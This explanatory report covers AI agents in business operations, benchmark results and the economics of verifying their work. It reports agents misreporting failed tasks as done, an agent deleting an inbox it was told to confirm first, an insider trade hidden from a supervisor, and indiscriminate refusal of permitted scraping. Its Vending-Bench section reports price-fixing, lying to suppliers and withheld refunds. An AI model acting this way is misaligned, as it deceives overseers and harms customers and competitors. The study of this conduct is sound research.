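# AI agents running business operations, and the problem of overseeing them

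## What business agents do and what overseeing them involves

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal someone gave it. Companies now use agents to buy stock, answer customers, screen job applicants, write software and keep accounts. The model is usually a large language model, the same kind used in chatbots, but in an agent the text it produces can send an email or move money. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the research, defines such systems by the objective a person delegates to them and by whether the outcome meets the task's requirements, regardless of which software they use or how long they run.

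Agents use outside services, such as email, a browser, a database or a payment account, through plug-ins, also called tools or connectors. The business that puts an agent to work is its deployer, and the company that built the model is the developer. If a shop runs its purchasing on Anthropic's Claude, the shop is the deployer and Anthropic is the developer. Oversight is everything people do to monitor, check, stop, correct or reverse what an agent does. Much of it falls to the deployer, which knows what it wanted done and receives the invoices for what the agent buys.

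### How an agent works

The model only takes in and produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns its output into actions. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that the main harnesses share. The harness assembles a context containing the goal, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a record of events so far. The model processes this and produces either a tool request, such as looking up item 4471 in the stock database, or a statement that the task is finished. The harness runs any requested tool, adds the result to the context and returns everything to the model. On long tasks, the record outgrows what the model can process at once, so the harness condenses it, which can lose details.

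Suppose a shop is running low on phone chargers, and someone tells its agent to restock them for under $600.

| Step | What the agent does | What changes outside the model | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check stock | Reads the inventory and recent sales | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Search | Compares suppliers' web pages | Almost nothing, though strangers' text enters the context | Nothing to undo |
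| Email | Asks a supplier for a quote and haggles | The supplier learns the shop's needs and may rely on what the agent wrote | A correction can follow, but the supplier has read the first email |
| Order | Submits a purchase order | The shop may now owe money | Depends on the cancellation terms |
| Pay | Charges a card or sends a transfer | Money leaves the account | The shop can dispute a card charge; a transfer is harder to recover |
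| Bookkeeping | Records the cost and the expected delivery | Staff, tax filings and the agent's own next run now rely on the entry | Easy, once someone notices |

The first two steps are mostly harmless on their own. But if the agent misreads a pack of ten as a single charger, it will order and pay for the wrong number. Web pages and supplier emails can also contain prompt injection, hidden text that an agent mistakes for an instruction. Recording the order matters too, because if the agent forgets, it will find the shelf still low on its next run and may well buy the chargers again.

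### From chat plug-ins to agent platforms

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to plug-ins in March 2023, which let the chatbot search for flights or fill a grocery basket through other companies' services. Within days, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The model split a goal into smaller tasks, attempted one, read the result and picked the next. AutoGPT attracted a lot of attention, but it accomplished little and often repeated the same steps without making progress.

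Those early agents could use only the services that a programmer had connected them to. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the mouse and typing. OpenAI followed with its Operator agent in January 2025. Anthropic also made connections easier to build in November 2024 by publishing the Model Context Protocol, a common format that lets one connector serve many models. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) names it alongside Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents communicate with each other.

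By early 2026 some agents ran around the clock. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported on early users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines. Bret Greenstein, a consulting executive, had an agent get his clothes to the dry cleaner, a task structured like the charger purchase but without the payment. The agent emailed the cleaner, arranged the pickup time, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the collection and told him when the job was done.

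In February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which businesses build agents and manage their permissions. The scale of delegation has also grown. According to Anthropic's product page, Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, runs engineering work for days and coordinates hundreds of subagents (agents to which another agent hands part of a job), sometimes more than a thousand. A person who delegates to such a system may be overseeing hundreds of agents without having seen most of their instructions.

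### How capable agents are in December 2026

Three tests of professional work give a rough idea of what AI agents can currently do. They measure success differently, so their scores are not directly comparable.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a freelance project well enough that a paying client would accept it. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from professionals on Upwork, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work and a median price of $200. Human graders compare the agent's files with the professional's. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in October, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 15.8% by July 2026, and Anthropic lists 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, about twice the score of any other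 model in its table. This rise is very fast, but it is only indirect evidence about running a business, because the index leans toward design, video and 3D modelling and leaves out projects that require working directly with the client.

The tasks in *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) are closer to routine office work. They come from workflows that customers of Zapier, where Shepard and Salimans work, try to automate in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. In one task, two meetings clash, and the agent must find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the lower-priority meeting as rescheduled and post a summary to the right chat channel. A program then checks the final state of the simulated applications and gives no partial credit. The best model scored 9.9% in April 2026. By November, Anthropic's table had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon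 at 53.9% and Fable 5.2 at 51.4%. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* now shows the newer Gemini 4 Neon leading or tying in four of the six functions. The top score in each function ranges from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. If the functions carry roughly equal weight, no single model can score much above 58% overall.

These scores probably understate how well agents handle everyday work, because Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder whenever models passed them easily, by adding decoy records and overriding rules. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Haiku 4.5 passed 97%.

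The widest of the three is Agents' Last Exam, which Sun and colleagues assembled from projects that experts in 55 fields had already completed in their own jobs. Scripts grade the results, mostly against a reference the agent cannot see. In June 2026 the best agent fully passed 24% of the public tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page now lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%. Part of that gain comes from a new selection of tasks. The older GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2% of the first version and 42.6% of the second. On full passes, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 0.6 points. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a lead of 5.5 points, but that comparison uses partial credit and covers 122 tasks for Astra against 113 for Fable, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

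For oversight, the gap between partial credit and full passes is more informative. In a slightly earlier ranking on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page, Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available credit but fully passed only 45.9% of tasks. Much of the failed work is therefore mostly right, which makes it harder for a reviewer to reject than plainly bad work.

Only 19 of the 122 tasks in that version concern business and finance, and two are legal. Results are lower on narrower tests of regulated work. The best listed model scores 25.1% on SnorkelFinance 2.0, which covers financial analysis and compliance. *READY or Not* (2026) raises the more basic concern that tests of this kind mainly measure whether the work gets done and how well, which does not show whether a company can rely on the agent in operation.

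### Four points at which a person can check

A deployer can review an agent's plan, each action before it happens, the finished output, or the results afterwards. Most arrangements combine these checks, and each check catches different mistakes.

Checking an agent's plan takes little effort. Before the agent contacts anyone, it writes out what it intends to do (three suppliers, $600, delivery by Friday), and a manager agrees or objects. This catches a misunderstood goal, but it can't catch much that depends on what the agent finds later. For example, a supplier may be out of stock and offer a substitute, which takes the agent outside a plan that was sound when the manager approved it.

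Checking each action beforehand gives the tightest control. The agent issues an approval prompt, a request for permission to take one particular action, and waits. This arrangement, in which a person must approve an action or output before it takes effect, is called a human in the loop. Approving every action would require many decisions. In the April runs of AutomationBench, the leading models made between 30 and 44 tool calls per task on average. Many of those calls only read data, so a sensible deployer would require approval for emails, orders and payments but not for searches. Someone still has to decide correctly in advance which actions need approval.

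It also matters whether the agent itself or the software around it is responsible for pausing for approval. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before acting on her inbox. As Goldman recounts, the workflow had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in the real one the agent lost the instruction, which was only in its context, and deleted everything. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose that the surrounding software should enforce the checkpoints, so that they don't depend on the model's self-restraint. For example, a payment tool that can't run without a manager's approval would block a payment even if the agent forgot to ask.

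Checking the finished output suits work that ends in a document or file, because the deployer can hold it back until someone has read it. It suits the charger purchase less well, because the agent has already spent the money by the time it reports. The reviewer also can't rely on the agent's report. When the leading models failed an AutomationBench task in April, they usually claimed success anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 72% of its failures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. It was common for an agent to handle only some of a list of, say, twelve emails and then write a summary as if it had handled them all. A reviewer has to go back to the inbox and count to notice this. Visual work can also mislead a reviewer. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5 had answered one architecture brief with an attractive picture from an image generator, which would have passed a quick look on its own, and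 a crude, malformed 3D model.

Checking the results afterwards means reading the bank statement, counting the boxes that arrive and listening to complaints. Some faults, such as a supplier shipping late, can't be found any other way. It works well for small, reversible mistakes but poorly for large, irreversible ones.

Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant who builds such systems for executives, told Goldman that the real skill is deciding which tasks to hand off fully, which to review quickly and which to leave to people. For the shop, that might mean letting the agent search without review, having someone skim each supplier email, and requiring a manager's approval for any payment to a new account.

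### Whether the work is correct, and whether it is lawful

At any of these points, a checker has to decide whether the work is correct and whether it is lawful. The work is correct if the agent ordered the right chargers, bought enough of them, stayed within the budget and entered the purchase properly in the books. The purchase order can look excellent despite legal problems. For example, the chargers may lack a safety certificate that the shop needs to sell them, or the agent may have won its discount by telling the supplier about a made-up rival quote.

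Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran a variant of AutomationBench on 657 of Zapier's private tasks and counted an objective only if the model broke none of the task's rules. On the current ranking, *AutomationBench-AA*, Gemini 4 Neon completes 94% of objectives but scores 79.3% once violations count. The difference of about 15 points is work that the agent finished while breaking a rule. Violations are easy to detect in this test because its designers wrote the rules down and a program can check for them. Detecting them in a real shop is harder, since the agent doesn't get a complete list of the laws that apply to a product such as a phone charger.

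The two questions also call for different evidence. An employee can check whether the order was correct by comparing the delivery with the shelf. Checking whether it was lawful requires someone to read the agent's emails, ask for the certificate and know that the shop needs one. Staff will notice a wrong delivery within a week, but an uncertified charger may sell well for months before a regulator or an injured customer brings the problem to light. Until then, it can even raise the shop's margins, since uncertified chargers are likely to be cheaper, and a manager who judges the agent by those margins would see nothing wrong.

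## Why checking does not keep up with output: the arithmetic and the economics

One person can read every order an agent places if there are ten a week, but when agents take thousands of actions a day, that person can read only a small fraction and misses most of the faults. Simple arithmetic shows how many are missed and why adding reviewers or a second checker helps less than one might expect.

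### How many faults get through

Suppose a firm's agents produce N outputs or actions a day, and a fraction p of them contain a fault. People review a fraction s of the outputs (the review share) and notice a fraction d of the faults put before them (the catch rate). The agents make Np faults. If reviewers pick outputs at random, they see a fraction s of those faults and catch a fraction d of what they see. The number of faults that get through is therefore

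Np(1 − sd).

Suppose AI agents take 2,000 actions a day and 1% of them are faulty, which makes 20 faults. Reviewers check 5% of the actions and catch 60% of the faults they see. On an average day they see one fault and catch 0.6, so 19.4 get through. The 60% is an assumption; experiments on human reviewers, covered later, measure the actual rate.

Because the formula multiplies s by d, improving one does little while the other stays low. A perfect reviewer who sees 5% of the actions still lets 19 of the 20 faults through. A firm that reviews everything at a 60% catch rate lets only 8 through, but at two minutes per action, reviewing 2,000 actions a day takes about 67 hours, which is full-time work for more than eight people. In TechTarget's *Controlling AI models is harder than building them*, Gartner analyst Tori Paulman calls this kind of "human approval factory" an expensive bottleneck.

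Two minutes may be enough to check a purchase order, but a report takes longer. The reader has to find its main claims, locate the evidence for each, work out the unstated assumptions and test whether the evidence supports the conclusion. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but everyone who needs to verify it has to reconstruct it.

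If the agents take more actions while the staff and the fault rate stay the same, all the additional faults go undetected. Staff who can review 100 actions a day catch 0.6 faults a day whether the agents take 2,000 actions or 20,000, so the number of undetected faults rises from 19.4 a day to 199.4.

Firms can do better than random selection by reviewing the outputs most likely to be wrong. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much this reduces review on six document-heavy workflows from financial services, allowing no more than 1% of output elements to remain wrong afterward. When the AI tool gave only answers, people had to review all of them because nothing indicated where to look. When it also gave sources and a confidence level for each answer, they had to review only 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Halving the work would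 still leave the firm above with about 33 hours of review a day.

The saving also depends on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. When Ahuja's tools summarised real public filings, their scores did this at 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) develops a procedure that uses such scores to keep the share of errors that go undetected below a chosen target with as few audits as possible. If the scores are no better than chance, the procedure saves little, because a firm would have to audit about 90% of its output to let no more than 10% of errors through, even if its auditors never missed one.

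### What a sample can reveal

Checking a small sample can warn a firm of a common fault, though it won't stop many faults. If a fraction q of outputs are faulty, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^n. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes testing whether staff understand research that AI has done for them, uses this formula to work out how many audits to run. If a quarter of audits would find a failure, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. For a breach that occurs once in 1,000 actions, the same chance requires 4,603 checks, which is more than two days of the example firm's entire output.

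A daily sample of 100 has about a 9.5% chance of containing such a breach. A reviewer who catches 60% of the breaches in the sample has a 5.8% chance of noticing one on any given day. The firm therefore waits 17 days on average for its first warning, and its agents commit about 34 breaches in that time.

Most days the reviewers find nothing, and a manager may take this as evidence that the agents behave well. Medical researchers use the rule of three to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial suffers it, and the same rule applies to these checks. If n checks find no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This limit is the rate q at which n checks would find nothing only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n when n is larger than about 30.

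For the example firm, 100 clean checks are compatible with a breach rate as high as 3%, or 60 breaches a day. Twenty clean days lower the limit to 0.15%, or 3 a day. These figures assume that reviewers notice every breach they see. If they catch only 60%, the limit becomes 3/(0.6n), where n is the number of checks, and twenty clean days are compatible with up to 5 breaches a day. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* accordingly advises researchers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm as well as how many patients it followed. The firm has to start counting again whenever it switches to a new model or gives the agent a new tool, because the old checks were of a different system.

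### Why a second checker may add little

A firm might add a second checker, either another employee or another AI model. If each checker misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If they always miss the same faults, 10% get past both and the second checker adds nothing. In general, if each misses a fraction m of faults and the correlation between their misses is r, the fraction that gets past both is m² + r·m(1 − m). *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses this formula for auditors.

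Several studies have measured how strongly AI models' errors correlate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of short texts relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39 on the main dataset. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

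| Correlation between misses | Faults that both checkers miss | Where a similar correlation appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | Independent checkers, by assumption |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | Human forecasters |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | AI judges of short texts (Kohli) |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | AI forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) |
| 1 | 10.0% | Identical blind spots, by assumption |

None of these studies covered faults in agents' work, so the middle rows are only illustrations, but those rows show what a firm can lose by assuming that its checkers err independently. At a correlation of 0.39, a second checker that catches 90% of faults on its own catches only about 55% of those the first one missed. Adding more checkers of the same kind soon stops helping. Kohli estimates that the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and that no panel with this correlation could provide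 more than 2.6 independent judges' worth.

Better models may not stop a checker from making the same mistakes as the agent it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and the rate was higher among more accurate models. A firm that upgrades both its agent and its checker may get fewer errors overall, but the two may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

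In the extreme case, a model checks its own work. Ahuja had the tools re-read their answers against the source and correct them. Accuracy rose in 4 configurations and fell in 11 compared with the same tools without self-checking, a difference small enough to be chance. Each run took more than twice as long.

Checkers can make correlated errors even when they don't share a model. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, a human reviewer and an AI checker can both approve an incorrect invoice that looks right.

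A conventional program that compares each invoice with the order and the delivery receipt is a more useful second checker because it shares none of the agent's learned blind spots. But it will make the same mistake as the agent if both read the same incomplete records, and it tests only what its author thought to include.

### Why lawfulness is harder to check than function

The model so far treats all faults alike, but legal faults usually have a lower catch rate and take longer to check.

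One reason checking does not keep up with output is that the same action can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether agents respect bans on scraping, the automated copying of website content. Of 1,895 popular sites, 1,626 prohibited it. The copied page looks the same either way, so a reviewer has to consult each site's rules. A program that automated this step by reading only robots.txt, the file in which sites give instructions to automated visitors, would miss 63% of the bans, because 1,024 of the sites stated theirs only in their terms of service.

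When simply told to scrape a page, five of the six agents almost never complied with the bans, and the sixth did so 11% of the time. Pasting the site's rules into the prompt raised compliance above 70% for three of them. Refusing everything is not a solution either. When told to ignore the rules, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 99.7% of the prohibited jobs but also 98.5% of the permitted ones, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test that covered only prohibited sites. Ordinary employees may not do much better, since 180 human participants complied at rates similar to the agents' and refused permitted jobs much more often.

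Whether an action is legal can also depend on what the agent knew or intended. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, made an illegal insider trade and hid the reason from its supervisor. The order to buy shares would have looked the same if the agent had acted on public news. To detect the breach, a reviewer needs a record of what the agent read before it traded.

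Sometimes the fault is something the agent didn't do. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) gives the example of an agent that skips a required consent check. The customer record it produces can be accurate in every field, so a reviewer who reads only the output will find nothing wrong.

The hardest breaches to catch are those that exist only as a pattern. Suppose agents at two competing shops agree not to sell chargers below $15. Either shop could lawfully choose a $15 price on its own, so the breach lies in the agreement. Someone who reviews the prices one at a time will never catch it, even after reading every price. An agent that screens job applicants may give a plausible reason for each rejection while rejecting older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones. A program can easily compare the rates, but someone has to think of making that comparison.

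Finally, the checker may have the wrong answer. In Ahuja's study, one task was to classify clients under European financial rules. The answer key for one case wrongly listed a client as meeting the size thresholds, although its figures fell just below all of them. Two models lost marks for the correct answer, and a third looked perfect because it made the same error. All the automated checks passed, and the mistake was found only because a result looked implausible. Ahuja could afterwards re-derive most of the answers from the documents, but found no independent way to confirm those that rest on legal judgement.

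The models scored 89% on this legal classification task and only 80% on reconciling account balances, so legal questions are not always harder for the agent. But a reviewer can easily show that a balance is wrong by adding up the transactions again, and may need a lawyer to settle a disputed classification.

### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues turn the mismatch between output and review into an economic theory. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of having an agent do a task. The cost of verifying the result depends on people, and the paper models it as

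cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience.

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out how a piece of work turned out. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. The delay is a cost even when the inspection is short, because the person who approved the work remains responsible for it in the meantime. Experienced reviewers can anticipate the outcome, but they also earn more. If their wages rise faster than their efficiency, expert review costs more per task.

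In this theory, a firm can safely give a task to an agent only if the agent is cheaper than a person and verifying the work costs less than the firm is willing to spend. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks meet the first condition but not the second. Catalini and colleagues call this group of tasks the runaway risk zone. Firms are tempted to give these tasks to agents anyway and check only samples of the work.

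A break-even calculation shows when a firm would choose to check. Reviewing one more action prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, where p is the fault rate, d is the share of faults that review catches, and L is the average loss from a fault that gets through. Review pays if it costs less than that. A two-minute review at $30 an hour costs $1, so with a 1% fault rate and a 60% catch rate, it pays only if an escaped fault costs more than about $167 on average. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) applies the same logic to successive levels of checking. In its model, a check removes only the errors an agent inherits from earlier steps, so even a perfect check helps little if the agent makes most of its mistakes afterwards.

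Near the break-even point, a better model can lead to more escaped faults. Suppose each escaped fault costs $170. At a 1% fault rate, the firm gains slightly from reviewing all 2,000 actions, and 8 faults get through each day. If a better model lowers the fault rate to 0.9%, review costs more than it saves. A firm that follows the calculation stops reviewing, and 18 faults get through each day, more than twice as many as before. Real firms don't switch so cleanly, but *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) derives similar jumps for individual workers, who can move abruptly from checking an AI's work to accepting it unchecked after a small change in ability.

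A firm also tends to count only the losses it bears itself. If an uncertified charger causes $1,000 of harm on average and the shop pays $100 of it, a $1 review prevents $6 of expected harm but saves the shop only 60 cents. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to verify too little wherever liability is weak. They propose strict liability and mandatory insurance, which would make firms bear more of the cost of the harm.

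*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) complicates this conclusion with a model in which agents may divert computing capacity from useful work to tasks their owners never authorised. When all firms verify more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the reduction in diversion disappears, so more verification does not necessarily make people better off. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still help. In both papers the balance between building and checking matters, but Pinter's model suggests that whether more checking helps depends on where the money for it comes from.

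Both models are theoretical, and their results depend on their assumptions. Catalini and colleagues predict a widening gap because they expect computing to grow faster than the human capacity to verify. They accept that better monitoring tools could narrow it. They also expect a shortage of reviewers, because people learn to judge work by doing it and agents are taking over the junior tasks. They cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That finding is consistent with the prediction, but it does not show that firms will run short of experienced reviewers.

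### When the problem is smaller than it looks

Many outputs are easy to verify. A mathematician can confirm a proof without knowing how an AI found it, and a test suite can run thousands of checks on a program in minutes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that where such tests exist, agents can correct much of their own work, so people spend less effort on each task. For routine reports without an automatic test, human review grows in proportion to the volume. Ahuja similarly argues that using AI to extract fields from a document can be worthwhile even if people check every field, because finding a number on the page is much quicker than producing the whole table. This reasoning holds when the check covers everything that matters, but a count of the delivered chargers, for instance, leaves out their safety certificates.

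Many errors are also reversible. According to an opinion article on Mondaq, agents working in mailboxes and file servers usually leave a way to recover, while payments and regulated advice have much more serious consequences. Small mistakes can take far less time to repair than to prevent. If each of the 19.4 escaped faults takes fifteen minutes to put right, repairs take about five hours a day, compared with 67 hours for full review. In that case the firm should not review everything. But someone has to notice the fault while it can still be undone, and the damage has to stay small until then. A customer who receives the wrong item will complain, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that the agent broke the law. And deleting scraped data does not undo the breach of the website's terms.

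The most important reply is that fault rates fall as models improve. On AutomationBench, the share of tasks that the best model failed roughly halved between April and November 2026. If the example firm's fault rate fell from 1% to 0.1% and its volume stayed the same, 2 faults a day would get through with no review, fewer than the 8 that get through at the 1% rate when people review everything.

This reply fails if volume grows faster than the fault rate falls. With a fault rate one-fifth as high and ten times as many actions, the agents make 40 faults a day instead of 20. The remaining faults also take longer to find. Reviewers in the example spend about 5.6 hours for each fault they catch at a 1% fault rate, and about 56 hours at 0.1%. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related result about confidence scores. When a test sample is so small that fewer than about one error is expected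 in it, no method can reliably tell whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A firm that uses these scores to choose what to review therefore needs larger test samples as its agents improve.

More capable agents may not comply better with the law. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models under identical conditions and found that their compliance with a regulation differed by up to 46 percentage points. Scores on standard benchmarks did not predict which models would comply. A firm whose agents make fewer ordinary mistakes therefore can't assume they also break fewer laws, and has to measure the two separately.

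## Simulated businesses: what agents do when told to make money

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, uses a simulated vending machine to study how an agent behaves after months in charge of a business, when breaking a rule would raise its profits. Tests made of separate office tasks can't show this, though they can show whether an agent breaks a rule while doing what someone asked. An agent that runs the machine for a simulated year has many chances to lie to a supplier, ignore a customer or fix prices with a competitor, and the researchers can read everything it writes.

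### How Vending-Bench works

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each agent starts with $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates and orders by email, moves the delivered goods from storage to the machine, and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weekday, season and weather. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

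Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the terms after making an attractive offer. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts and that it should do "whatever it takes" to maximise it, so every refund lowers its score.

In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. According to TechFeed, the agents in a July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. They could also report misconduct to management. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) recounts that every report received the same automatic reply, that it "may or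 may not be acted upon", and that nothing further happened.

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the first version of the test, when the main question was whether a model could keep a simple business going at all. Every model had runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. The best models now run the simulated vending machine profitably all year, but Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's average. As the models became more competent, attention shifted to how they made money.

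### Results by model

The table lists models in the order Andon Labs reported on them during 2026. The balances are averages over five or six runs in which the agent had no competitors. The price-fixing column refers to the Arena.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Price-fixing with rivals | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
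| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | In some games | None found |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Yes, but less often | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined in all six games | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No figure | None found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | None | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None | Yes |

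Opus 4.6 drew wide attention in February 2026 because it earned far more than its predecessors and behaved worse. According to Claude World, it recruited all three competitors in the Arena into a cartel, an agreement among rivals to keep prices up. The price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes the agent as writing, "My pricing coordination worked!" The agent also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

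Opus 4.6 also misled a supplier to win a 40% discount. It claimed to buy more than 500 units a month exclusively from that company, when it was also ordering from others. According to Inc., the agent offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. In its review of the year, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies.

GPT-5.5 then made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena without using most of these tactics, although it earned less when each ran alone. It quoted real competing prices to suppliers, whereas Opus 4.7 invented some. It also refunded every customer with a faulty item, while Opus 4.7 refunded none. Andon Labs' one reservation was that GPT-5.5 took part in some price cartels.

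Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that price-fixing was the only earlier kind of misconduct that remained in Opus 4.8, and that it occurred less often. In one case the agent wondered whether it would "get reported for" collusion. It reasoned that the simulation allowed messages between competitors and had no stated rule against coordinating prices, so it agreed to fix prices and raised those of its main drinks by about 34%. When Opus 4.8 refused such deals, it was usually to avoid a penalty, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons for staying honest. The difference matters for oversight because an agent that behaves well only to avoid a penalty has no reason to do so when it expects no one to check.

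Opus 4.8 was also bad at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it paid them more than $9,000 for a "membership".

The lies to suppliers returned with Fable 5, released in June. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds results from another business simulation, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but its emails were also more than twice as likely to propose coordination.

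Fable 5's reasoning shows that it colluded despite recognizing that price-fixing was illegal. In one run, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, as a price war shrank its margins, it considered an agreement with a competitor that "could pass as 'market stabilization' with plausible deniability". A reminder that price-fixing is illegal would therefore have given it no new information.

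Opus 5 set a record in July, averaging $11,182 in runs where it was the only agent. TechRepublic wrongly presents this as the result of competition between agents. In the Arena, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The headline of the article that TechFeed summarises also merges the two results when it says Opus 5 colluded "to win" the simulation. Collusion can't explain the record, because Opus 5 had no competitors to collude with in those runs.

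Opus 5 colluded in the Arena, but it also broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. It paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six games, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still finished first.

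The results changed again in the next round, in September. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 considered colluding roughly thirty times and decided against it every time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games between them.

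Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, ranked only 12th when Andon Labs tested it in November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports the company's explanation that the model spent the year suspecting it was being tested. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly.

Misconduct and profit are not consistently related across these models. GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance and never lied, while Fable 5 lied and colluded but earned less than Opus 4.7. This makes it less likely that the test forces models to cheat, and it suggests that a company can get profitable agents without accepting dishonest ones. It also means that profit is a poor guide to how an agent behaved.

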